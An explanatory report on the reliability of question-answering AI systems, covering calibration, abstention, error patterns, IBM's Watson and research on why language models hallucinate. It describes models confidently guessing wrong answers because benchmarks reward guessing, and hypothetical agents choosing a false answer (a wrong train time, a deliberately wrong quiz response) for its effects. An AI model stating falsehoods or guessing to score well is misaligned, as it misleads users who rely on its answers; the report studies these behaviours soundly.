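# Question-answering AI systems that do not act: how reliable they are, how their errors fall, and why they seem to have a personality

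## What a question-answering system is, and what it can be reliable at

A question-answering system takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. Examples include a chatbot when someone asks it for the boiling point of ethanol, and a search engine that writes its own paragraph above the links. In this report, *answering system* means any AI system that people use only to get answers, whatever its technology, and that takes no action in the world beyond replying. Writers on AI safety call an idealised, superhuman version an oracle. *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the discussion site LessWrong, describes it as a superintelligence designed only to answer questions.

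The usual contrast is with an *agent*, a system that selects its outputs for the effects they will have, in pursuit of a goal. Suppose someone asks both systems when the last train to Leeds leaves on Friday. The answering system returns 22:15. An agent with the goal of getting the traveller to Leeds might return the same time, buy the ticket, and rebook if the operator cancels the train. If the agent can only type, and its records show that the traveller is always ten minutes late, it may well reply 22:05. That answer is false, but it makes the traveller more likely to catch the train. The two systems differ in how they select their words, and nobody can tell from a single reply how its words were selected.

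*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a test: an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets prices for profit passes, because it would charge something else if its customers cared more about price. A rock blocking a pipe fails, because a wider pipe would not change the rock. A thermostat fails on its own but passes when considered together with its design process. If an engineer rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat carries on as before, but designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different one. The paper treats most systems trained by reward in the same way, because the training process adapts but the finished, frozen system does not. A language model is also frozen while it answers, which is one reason people who agree on all the facts about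 a chatbot can still disagree on whether to call it an agent.

*The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of 67 AI agents, acknowledges that no definition of "agent" is generally accepted. A much broader sense, common in AI textbooks, also covers anything that perceives an environment and acts on it. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, points out that a text window with a user at the other end counts as such an environment, so every chatbot is an agent in this broader sense.

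### How a language model produces an answer

Most answering systems now have a large language model at their core. In Shanahan's strict sense of the term, this is a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each token that might come next. It does nothing on its own, so an ordinary program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and calls the function again until the answer is complete. A second loop around this process alternates between the user's turns and the replies. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.08 after "The capital of Australia is", about one reply in twelve will name Sydney, even though the model and the question stay the same.

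A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. At zero, the program always picks that token, so the same question should get the same answer every time. In practice it often doesn't, and *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the cause to rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Other people's requests can therefore slightly change the probabilities behind an answer. When two tokens are nearly tied for most likely, a slight change can alter which one the program picks,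 and the rest of the answer builds on that token.

The probabilities come from training. Developers first train the model to predict enormous amounts of text. *Post-training* then turns the text predictor into an assistant, partly by rewarding the outputs that human raters prefer. Many models also learn to write out intermediate steps before the answer, called a chain of thought. This helps because the model then predicts the answer from those steps as well as from the question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, gives the example of a riddle about something that looks dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without written reasoning replied "sugar cube" and then justified that answer line by line. A reasoning model tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the coffee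 bean.

Some systems search the web as well. The model outputs a search query, the surrounding program runs it, and the text of the results joins the sequence. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 prompts to models from four companies and counted the searches. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of the prompts, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. More searching did not mean better answers. On the prompts where GPT-5.3-chat had searched, an automated judge rated its factuality at 3.50 out of 5, against 2.81 with search switched off; for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the figures were 3.29 with search and 3.41 without. (Amani and colleagues call all four systems agents. A system that only reads pages and then replies still fits the description of an answering system, but the border is not a sharp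 one.)

### Model, product and agent

GPT-5 is a model, though people use its name interchangeably with "ChatGPT". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. An agent can also run on GPT-5, but it needs more *scaffold*, the ordinary program code around a model that calls the model, gives it tools or acts on its answers. An agent's scaffold typically gives the model a goal, a memory and a browser, carries out the actions its output calls for, feeds the results back in, and repeats this until the task is done.

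A result about one of these things may not carry over to another. Amani and colleagues partly separated the model from the product by swapping the instructions that tell OpenAI's models when to search. The model o4-mini searched on 634 prompts under its own instructions and 478 under those of GPT-5.3-chat. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 prompts under its own instructions and 169 under those of o4-mini. So how often a model searched depended partly on the instructions, but more on the model itself.

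Whether a system acts also affects how reliable it needs to be. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) observes that a system that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. With a question-answering system, a person decides what to do with each answer, and how much this protects against errors depends on whether the person can tell which answers to doubt.

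### Five kinds of reliability

A single score for correct answers cannot distinguish a system that always fails on the same questions from one that fails just as often but at random, as Rabanser and colleagues point out. They tested 15 models, released over two years, as agents on two sets of tasks. They found that success rates climbed over that period, but reliability, which they measured separately, improved only slightly.

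For answers, five properties are worth keeping apart. Take an invented set of 100 factual questions and two invented systems:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions attempted (coverage) | 100 | 50 |
| Correct, out of all 100 (accuracy) | 70% | 47% |
| Correct, out of those attempted (precision) | 70% | 94% |
| Average stated confidence in attempted answers | 95% | 92% |
| Same response when asked again (consistency) | 98% | 75% |
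| Attempted answers that the cited page supports (grounding) | 40% | 90% |

System A has much higher *accuracy*, the share of all questions answered correctly. System B replies "I don't know" to half the questions, which is called *abstention*. This lowers its accuracy but raises its *precision*, the share of attempted answers that are correct. Real systems differ in the same way. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested models of that year on 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-4o declined 1% of them and got 38.2% right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 35% and got only 28.9% right, but its precision was higher, at 44.5% against 38.6%.

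Once a system can abstain, "error rate" has two meanings. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) distinguishes the chance that a question gets a wrong answer from the share of released answers that are wrong. For System B, the first is 3% and the second is 6%, and a vendor could accurately report either as the error rate.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. System A states 95% confidence but is right 70% of the time. The size of that gap is exaggerated, but overconfidence is realistic. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found an average stated confidence of 88% against 79% correct in 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Difficulty made a large difference. In one test the models guessed a person's age at death and gave the probability that the guess was within a given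 margin. For a margin of one year, they stated 34.2% on average, while the true chance, based on US life tables, was 9.6%. On easy questions the models tended to state too little confidence.

Good calibration can also be useless. A system that gave 70% confidence to each of 100 answers, and got 70 right, would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not show which 30 to check. To show that, it would have to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, which Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination. In their agent tests, calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination had improved on only one of two sets of tasks. A model's confidence can be measured by the number it writes down or by the probability it gave to the words of its answer, and a claim that a model is well calibrated has to specify which measure was used. *Not One Belief* (2026) compared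 such measures on the same conversations. Under an attempt at persuasion, the calibration error of the written number fell from 0.50 to 0.38, while that of the word probabilities rose from 0.23 to 0.41.

*Consistency* means giving the same answer when a question is repeated or reworded. It doesn't depend on whether the answer is true, so System A, which repeats nearly all its mistakes, scores very well on it. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, at temperature zero where that setting was available, and still found that agents that solved a task on one run often failed it on another. Many models also did worse when a request was reworded ("end my plan" in place of "cancel my subscription"), some much more than others.

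*Grounding* is the support an answer has from the sources it cites. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) propose that a cited passage P supports a statement s if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s". If the passage dates George Harrison's birth to February 1943 and his first solo album to November 1968, the statement that he was 25 at the time passes, even though the passage doesn't mention his age. The test is not meant to measure truth, so a faithful report of a mistaken web page passes, and a true statement fails if its link is irrelevant. On the four chat platforms that Amani and colleagues studied, at least 15 to 20% of the claims in search-based answers had no support in any page the system had cited or retrieved.

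Of the two invented systems, System A is better for a pub quiz, where a wrong guess does no harm. System B is better for questions about doses of medicine, though its user would have to accept "I don't know" as the answer half the time.

### Errors that cluster and errors that scatter

Asking System A the same question again is also a poor way to catch its errors, though the table only partly shows this. If it repeats 29 of its 30 wrong answers, asking again will expose only one of them.

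Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, illustrate error with teams of friends at a shooting arcade. Each team shares a rifle, and each member fires once. One team's shots land close together but away from the bullseye, so anyone could predict where another shot would land. The distance between the average shot and the bullseye is *bias*, the systematic part of error. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a summary by two of the three, describes another team whose shots land all over the target. Their average position is near the bullseye, but every shot misses it. The spread of individual shots around their average is *variance*, or scatter.

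For an answering system the target is one question, and each asking is a shot. The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932. A system that returns 1928 five times out of five is biased on that question. One that returns 1925, 1939, 1930, 1936 and 1930 has never been right, but its answers average exactly 1932. *Ensembling*, which means asking several times or asking several models and combining the answers, rescues the scattered system and does nothing for the biased one. (The fraction of total error that is scatter has a name, *error-incoherence*, and runs from 0 to 1.)

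Another advantage of scatter is that repeating a question can reveal it. Someone who asks twice and gets two different years knows that at least one is wrong, without looking anything up. Wei and colleagues asked models the same questions 100 times each and found that the more often a model gave its most common answer, the more likely that answer was to be correct. But repeating a question doesn't reveal bias, because five identical replies can all be wrong.

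### What would count as a personality

Users also describe chatbots as cautious, chatty or eager to please. These descriptions contain a testable claim if "personality" means a stable pattern of response across unrelated questions. A habit of praising whatever the user brings, whether a poem or a tax plan, would count. Repeatedly giving the wrong date for the bridge would not, because that error concerns a single fact.

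A readiness to abstain would do the same. In tests by Wei and colleagues, on questions ranging from science and politics to art and television, Claude 3 Haiku declined to answer 75.3% and GPT-4o mini declined 0.9%. Both models got fewer than one question in ten right, so a difference in knowledge hardly explains the gap. It looks much more like a difference in manner. Post-training is an obvious possible source, though these figures alone cannot settle that.

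A pattern of this kind describes only outputs and leaves open whether anything lies behind them. Shanahan urges similar care with the word "belief", which he thinks applies most naturally to creatures that go and look at the world and change what they do as a result. A simple chatbot cannot do this; for example, it cannot go and check whether a pot is full.

Of the ten cases that follow, three are about reliability (IBM's Watson, quizzes of obscure facts, and Google's AI Overviews). Three are about the pattern of errors (ChatGPT under repeated questioning, a measurement of how random a model's mistakes are, and the mistakes that different models share). Two are about agency (the Oracle AI proposal of 2012 and LawZero's Scientist AI), and two are about personality (questionnaires given to language models and the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more flattering). Each is included because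 someone measured one of these properties, designed a system around it, or changed it by accident.

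## IBM's Watson: answering only when confident

In February 2011, IBM's Watson computer system beat two of the strongest human players of *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz. IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*, a page of company history, describes a room-size machine with 2,880 processor cores and no internet connection. Watson did not use a language model, and its win would not be surprising today, but the way its designers handled uncertainty is still relevant. Watson attached a probability to each answer and usually stayed silent when the probability was too low.

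Under the quiz's rules, staying silent can be better than guessing. Three contestants see a clue, and the first to press a buzzer may respond. A correct response earns the clue's dollar value, while a wrong one loses that amount and gives the other players a chance to respond. By convention, contestants phrase their responses as questions, such as "What is Chicago?" The clues come in categories, with titles that range from plain subjects like "science" to puns like "tutu much" for ballet.

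### From clue to confidence

*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes how the system handled a clue about a man who received a presidential pardon on 8 September 1974. Watson first analysed the grammar and looked for a word that indicated the type of answer, which here was only "he". It then searched its stored encyclopedias, news articles and databases, and extracted several hundred candidate answers. The designers aimed to have the right answer among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of clues, and later steps could not recover it if the search missed it.

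A quick filter cut the list to about 100 candidates. Watson then searched again for each one, adding the candidate to the words of the clue. One search retrieved the passage "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." More than 50 scoring programs then rated the evidence in different ways. One counted shared words and gave Ford and Nixon nearly the same score, because the passage mentions both. Another compared grammatical structure and scored Nixon higher, because he received the pardon. Others checked places and dates. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the two leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau, and a date check ruled out Thoreau, who lived in the nineteenth century.

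The last step turned all these scores into one number. According to Murdock and Tesauro, in *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson*, the system multiplied each score by a weight, added up the results to get a total E, and converted the total into a confidence:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−E))

A total of 0 gives a confidence of 50%, a total of 2 gives 88%, and a total of −2 gives 12%. Watson learned the weights from about 25,000 old clues with known answers, giving the most weight to the scores that best separated right answers from wrong ones. It took the candidate with the highest confidence and buzzed only if that confidence was above a threshold. Processing a clue took two hours on a single processor, but only three to five seconds when the work was spread across 2,500 cores.

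### Precision against coverage

With a higher threshold, the system answers fewer questions, but a larger share of its answers are right if the confidence numbers carry any information. Ferrucci and colleagues plot this trade-off as a curve of precision against coverage, which they call "percent answered".

Their example has two imaginary systems, each of which would get 40 out of 100 questions right if it had to answer them all. One has perfect confidence estimation, so every answer it gets right ranks above every answer it gets wrong. If it attempts only the 50 questions at the top of its ranking, they include all 40 that it gets right, and its precision is 80%. The other system's confidence has nothing to do with whether it is right. Its top 50 questions contain about 20 right answers, so its precision is still 40%. The same arithmetic gives the rest of the curve:

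| Questions attempted, out of 100 | Precision with perfect confidence | Precision with uninformative confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 40% |
| 80 | 50% | 40% |
| 50 | 80% | 40% |
| 40 | 100% | 40% |

A test that forced both systems to answer everything could not tell them apart.

The curve depends only on how the confidences rank the answers, a property Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination. Halving every confidence would leave the curve unchanged, but a system with a fixed threshold of 50% would then never buzz, so Watson also needed calibration.

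Real systems fell between the two extremes. PIQUANT, an older IBM system that the team spent four weeks adapting to the quiz, was right on 47% of the 5% of clues it was most confident about, and on 13% of all clues. A plain text search did better than a database lookup when both had to answer everything, but the search was barely more precise on the clues it was most confident about. The lookup's confidence was a better guide to whether its answer was right, but only on the few clues it could match to its database.

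To measure the human competition, the team analysed nearly 2,000 old games. Winners had typically answered 40 to 50% of the clues, with a precision of 85 to 95%. Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row in 2004 and later played against Watson, answered 62% of the clues on average, with 92% precision. The percentages of clues answered understate how many answers the contestants knew, because a contestant who knows the answer can still lose the race to the buzzer. The designers concluded that Watson would need to answer about 70% of clues, with more than 80% precision, in three seconds or less.

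At the end of 2008, Watson had about 70% precision at 70% coverage and took two hours per clue on one processor. By the time of the 2010 paper, precision at the same coverage had risen to about 85%, and Watson answered more than 85% of questions within five seconds. These results beat the precision target, but not clearly the speed target.

A comparison elsewhere in the paper helps estimate how much of this came from good confidence. It suggests that Watson's accuracy was somewhere near 70% when it answered everything. Uninformative confidence would then have given about 70% precision at 70% coverage, and perfect confidence close to 100%. Watson's 85% was about halfway between the two. Murdock and Tesauro also report that precision fell at every level of coverage without the components that check whether a candidate is the right type of thing, such as a city or a person. The loss was larger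 at 70% coverage than at 100%, so these components helped to show which answers to trust as well as to find them.

### Why the threshold was 50%

For most of a game, Watson's confidence threshold for answering was near 50%. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014) argue in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* that this maximised its expected score. A player with confidence c who answers a $1,000 clue can expect to gain 1,000c − 1,000(1 − c) dollars, which is positive only if c is above 50%. If a wrong answer lost three times as much as a right one earned, the break-even point would be 75%. If wrong answers carried no penalty, the best strategy would be to answer every time, which is part of the reason chatbots guess so often.

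Former contestants who played practice games against Watson were surprised that the threshold was so low, and some objected loudly. They had a point, because Watson was slightly overconfident around 50%, and its wrong answers at that level often helped its opponents find the right one. But when a player stays silent, the others get a chance to answer. Tesauro and colleagues took this into account and found that the best threshold for an average human contestant early in a game was even lower, at about 44%.

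### The Toronto error

Watson had to answer two kinds of clue however low its confidence, so its coverage on them was 100%. Each game has three hidden clues called Daily Doubles, and the player who finds one bets some money and must respond. The game ends with a single clue, Final Jeopardy, on which all the players bet.

In the first of Watson's two televised games against Jennings and Brad Rutter, the Final Jeopardy category was U.S. Cities. The clue described a city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a World War II battle. Both men correctly answered Chicago, but Watson answered "What is Toronto?????"

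David Ferrucci, who led the project, explains in *Computer Wins on ‘Jeopardy!’* (Markoff, 2011) that Watson gave the category title little weight because, in the data, the right answers under titles like "U.S. Cities" had included countries, European cities and mayors. The blog post *Computers and Language* (2011) reproduces a longer explanation from IBM, which adds that the words "US city" would have counted for much more if they had been in the clue itself. Watson also found little evidence connecting either city's airports with the war, and Chicago was a very close second. IBM mentions two other sources of confusion: some American towns are also called Toronto, and the Canadian city's baseball team plays in the American League. These two look more like guesses, since IBM says only that Watson "probably" picked them up from the text it processed. The low weight on titles is a firmer explanation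 because it came from training, and it was sensible given categories like "tutu much".

Accounts differ on how confident Watson was in its answer, "Toronto." *IBM's Watson Wins in 'Jeopardy,' Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography* (Rashid, 2011) gives a figure of about 30%. An account of a panel discussion with IBM staff that week gives about 13% for Toronto and 11% for Chicago. The higher figure may come from confusion with a Daily Double earlier in the same game, which Watson answered correctly with 32% confidence. Both figures for Toronto are far below 50%, so Watson would not have answered an ordinary clue at that confidence. Silicon UK reports that Watson also gave a wrong answer with low confidence on another Daily Double, choosing "Dorothy Parker" at 14% over the right answer, *The Elements of Style*, at 10%.

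The mistake cost Watson only $947. Some accounts give the wager as $975, but IEEE Spectrum's *Watson AI Crushes Humans in Second Round of Jeopardy* puts Watson's score at $36,681 before the clue and $35,734 after it. Players bet before they see the clue, so the small bet can't quite be a sign that Watson knew it didn't know the answer, as Rashid's report presents it. *Watson's wagering strategies* (Tesauro, 2011) explains that the program that set the bet predicted Watson's chance of being right from the category title, using its record on thousands of old categories. The title was therefore one of the main inputs to the bet, though it had hardly counted when Watson chose its answer. Tesauro and colleagues list US Cities among the categories where the prediction was unusually low. The scores also mattered. Rutter had $5,400 and Jennings $2,400, with a whole game still to play, so Watson had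 little to gain from a large bet.

### The programs around the answering core

Separate code handled betting, choosing the next clue and deciding whether to buzz. Tesauro and colleagues ran most of these strategy programs on a single server with a few cores, while a back end of about 3,000 cores worked out the answers. The strategy programs combined the answering system's confidence with the state of the game.

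Murdock and Tesauro acknowledge that the strategy code did not help Watson compute correct answers, but it did help Watson win. In simulated games, Watson won 50% of the time with simple strategies and 70% with the full set. Speed also helped. Markoff reports that Watson could press the buzzer within 10 milliseconds and buzzed in first on 24 of the 30 clues in one round. Watson's final score of $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter, is therefore weak evidence of how reliable its answers were. The curves of precision against coverage, which IBM measured on thousands of clues without opponents, are much better evidence.

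Watson's answering core was an answering system, but Watson as a whole was an agent, because it chose its moves for their effect on its chance of winning. This could make its confidence threshold for buzzing change sharply near the end of a game. In one practice game, Watson had $28,000 before the last ordinary clue, worth $800, and its opponents had $13,500 and $12,800. The best threshold was zero, meaning that any answer was worth buzzing with, because a wrong answer would leave Watson no worse off than silence and a right one would give it a lead that neither opponent could overcome.

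Tesauro and colleagues found situations where the strategy program rated a wrong answer above a right one. Suppose the last clue before Final Jeopardy is worth $1,200, the leader has $18,800, and Watson is second with $10,000. The leader answers wrongly and drops to $17,600. If Watson also answers wrongly, it drops to $8,800, exactly half the leader's score. The leader can then guarantee at least a tie by betting nothing in Final Jeopardy, and will probably do so. Watson can then tie for first, which counts as a win in an ordinary game, by betting everything and answering correctly. If Watson instead answers the earlier clue correctly, it rises to $11,200. The leader then has to bet, and Watson probably needs the leader to get Final Jeopardy wrong.

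Like the false train time in the Leeds example, this answer is useful because of what it leads to. But only the strategy program would have chosen it for that reason. The core's estimate of which answer was correct did not depend on the score, and anyone who wanted just the answer could have taken it from the core. LawZero's Scientist AI, a much later design, also relies on keeping a predictor separate from the code that uses its predictions.

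## Quizzes of obscure facts: why chatbots guess

A wrong answer cost Watson money, so it was often better off not answering. Most tests of language models have no such penalty. In May 2025, the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call a plausible falsehood like this a *hallucination*.

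*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains such answers in two steps. First, learning to predict text makes some false statements almost unavoidable. Then the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing over saying "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revised the argument for the journal *Nature* and added experiments. Three of the four authors work or have worked for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

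### Why predicting text produces false statements

Training text contains many mistakes, and models repeat some of them. Kalai and colleagues exclude this cause of error by assuming that every statement in the training text is true, and they prove that a well-trained model would still produce false statements.

The proof compares writing statements with the simpler job of sorting them. Take a pile in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are false ones drawn at random, and mark each as valid or invalid. A language model can do this without further training, because it gives every statement a probability. If there are 1,000 possible false statements, the rule is to mark a statement valid when the model's probability for it is above 1 in 1,000. Kalai and colleagues then show that

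rate of falsehoods in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones, which is small when a question has many possible wrong answers. The term δ measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to all the statements above the 1-in-1,000 line with the total the training text gives them. If both terms are close to zero, a model that sorts 10% of the pile wrongly will write falsehoods at least about 20% of the time.

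The factor of 2 arises because the 1,000 false statements share half of the pile, so each makes up one part in 2,000. The model marks a false statement valid only if it would write that statement more than once in 1,000 tries. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate in writing as to the error rate in sorting. True statements that the model marks invalid lead to falsehoods less directly. If δ is small, the model gives the statements it marks invalid about as much total probability as the training text does. The true statements among them each get very little of that probability, so most of it goes to false ones.

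Models can easily sort correct text from incorrect text where there is a pattern to learn. They have seen so much correct spelling that they seldom misspell a greeting. Birthdays have no such pattern, since a person's name doesn't suggest a date, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also derives a minimum hallucination rate for facts like these. After the first stage of training, the rate should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, perhaps in an obituary, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. Suppose a birdwatcher logs 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the log. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20%. In the same way,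 the share of birthdays that appear once indicates how often a question will concern a birthday that doesn't appear at all. The model has learned that text often gives a date in such a place, so it gives one too, and a random guess is wrong 364 times out of 365.

The exact bound is slightly weaker:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of facts that appear once, |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples and δ at zero, the 20% becomes about 18%. The bound allows for training text that contains many honest statements of ignorance, so adding more of them would not remove the problem. It also fits the observation that models rarely get Einstein's birthday or a country's capital wrong, because these facts appear many times. Kalai and colleagues cite an empirical study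 by Miao and Kearns that largely confirms the relationship.

Other hallucinations need a different explanation. References to books and articles usually appear in several places, yet models have often invented them. One suggestion is that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. Models also miscount letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 put the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" at 2 or 3. It receives the word as chunks such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found one D.

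The argument so far applies to a model that has only learned to predict text, so it doesn't show that every answering system must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of questions and answers, combined with a calculator and programmed to reply "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Post-training could bring a language model closer to this behavior, and to some extent it has. The incentive part of the argument addresses why it hasn't gone further.

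### Scoring rules that reward a guess

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model that is right with probability c scores c points on average by answering and none by abstaining. Even a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Guessing therefore never lowers the score, and a developer who wants the highest score has no reason to teach the model to abstain.

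"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses an AI judge to grade replies on a ten-point scale. The judge's instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a reply that doesn't help the user, but 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some invented facts. Saying "I don't know" could therefore score lower than making something up on WildBench too.

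The remedy is an old one, and Watson's quiz used a version of it. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, the expected score from answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when c is greater than t. For a threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) The next table gives the expected score from answering at several levels of confidence. Abstaining always scores zero.

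| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |

Several national exams use or have used penalties like these, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state the penalty in the question itself, which they call an *open rubric*. No single penalty suits every use, because a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. When the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores best under some penalties and a bold one under others, but stating it means one model can do best under all of them by adjusting how readily it answers.

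The *Nature* paper shows how accuracy alone can hide a large difference in wrong answers. It reports results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions by Wei and colleagues. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined to answer 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the question said that only correct answers would earn credit and that the model should make its best guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini. Its lower score without those instructions had therefore come from abstaining.

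Another experiment added a simple check to four models. The model answers twice, then judges whether its two answers agree, and the system replies "I don't know" if they don't. The shares of wrong answers below come from subtracting one published score from another.

| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
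| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For Gemini 3 Pro, the check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers, and most people with a serious question would probably accept losing some right ones in exchange. But accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would leave the check out. With open rubrics, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is less impressive than it looks because the procedure was different there. The model could not gain by abstaining, so it chose the better of its two answers instead.

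### Calibration before and after post-training

The first stage of training tends to make a model well calibrated, at least in the probabilities it gives to words. The training program penalizes each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually followed, and adjusts the model to lower the average penalty. Suppose a model gives 90% to answers that are right 70% of the time. Its average penalty on these yes-or-no predictions is 0.76, but would be 0.61 if it gave them 70%, so training pushes the probability towards the true frequency.

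Kalai and colleagues reprint charts that OpenAI published in 2023 on GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good outputs, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options closely matched how often those options were right, but the match was worse afterward.

Suppose a model gives option B a 60% chance of being right and splits the rest among the other options. If training rewards only right answers, the model gets the most reward by always choosing B. Training therefore pushes its probability of writing "B" towards 100%, even though B is still right only 60% of the time. The model may still hold the 60% estimate internally, but the probability of writing "B" no longer reflects it.

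Poor calibration in this sense isn't always a fault. A model that imitates text perfectly will sometimes write a date for a person whose birthday it has never seen, because text usually gives one. A model that reliably writes "I don't know" in such cases imitates text less well but is a better source of answers. The *Nature* paper therefore says that models should be "poorly calibrated" after post-training, in the technical sense of δ. Users need a model to answer when its chance of being right is high enough and abstain otherwise. The 2025 paper calls this *behavioral calibration*, and a tester can check it by changing the penalty for wrong answers and counting right and wrong answers, without asking the model for a confidence figure.

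The four recent models that Kalai and colleagues ran on that test in February 2026 did badly. In all cases but one, they abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the extra check, so each would have done better by declining every question. Michael and colleagues also found overconfidence, though calibration had improved in the agent tests by Rabanser and colleagues. Early GPT-4 therefore illustrates one effect of post-training well, but it is a poor guide to how any current model behaves.

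### How often leading models guess

The most widely reported current measurements come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently of their developers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the firm's quiz of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy, leaving 3,000 in the current version. At the launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly.

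Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the test's "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. A rate of 59% means that the model gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, not that 59% of its answers were wrong.

That was the figure for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%. Astra's accuracy was second only to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which got 79% of all questions right. Fable's rate was about 57%, hardly lower than Astra's. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67, so it got about 12% of all questions wrong, out of the 21% it failed to answer correctly.

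Google's models guessed much less. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the guessing rate at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, notes that Carbon's rate was up from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, released a few weeks earlier. Carbon also led the quiz's overall ranking when it came out, so it cannot have declined most of the questions. The rate also depends on the effort setting, and at medium effort Carbon's was 4%.

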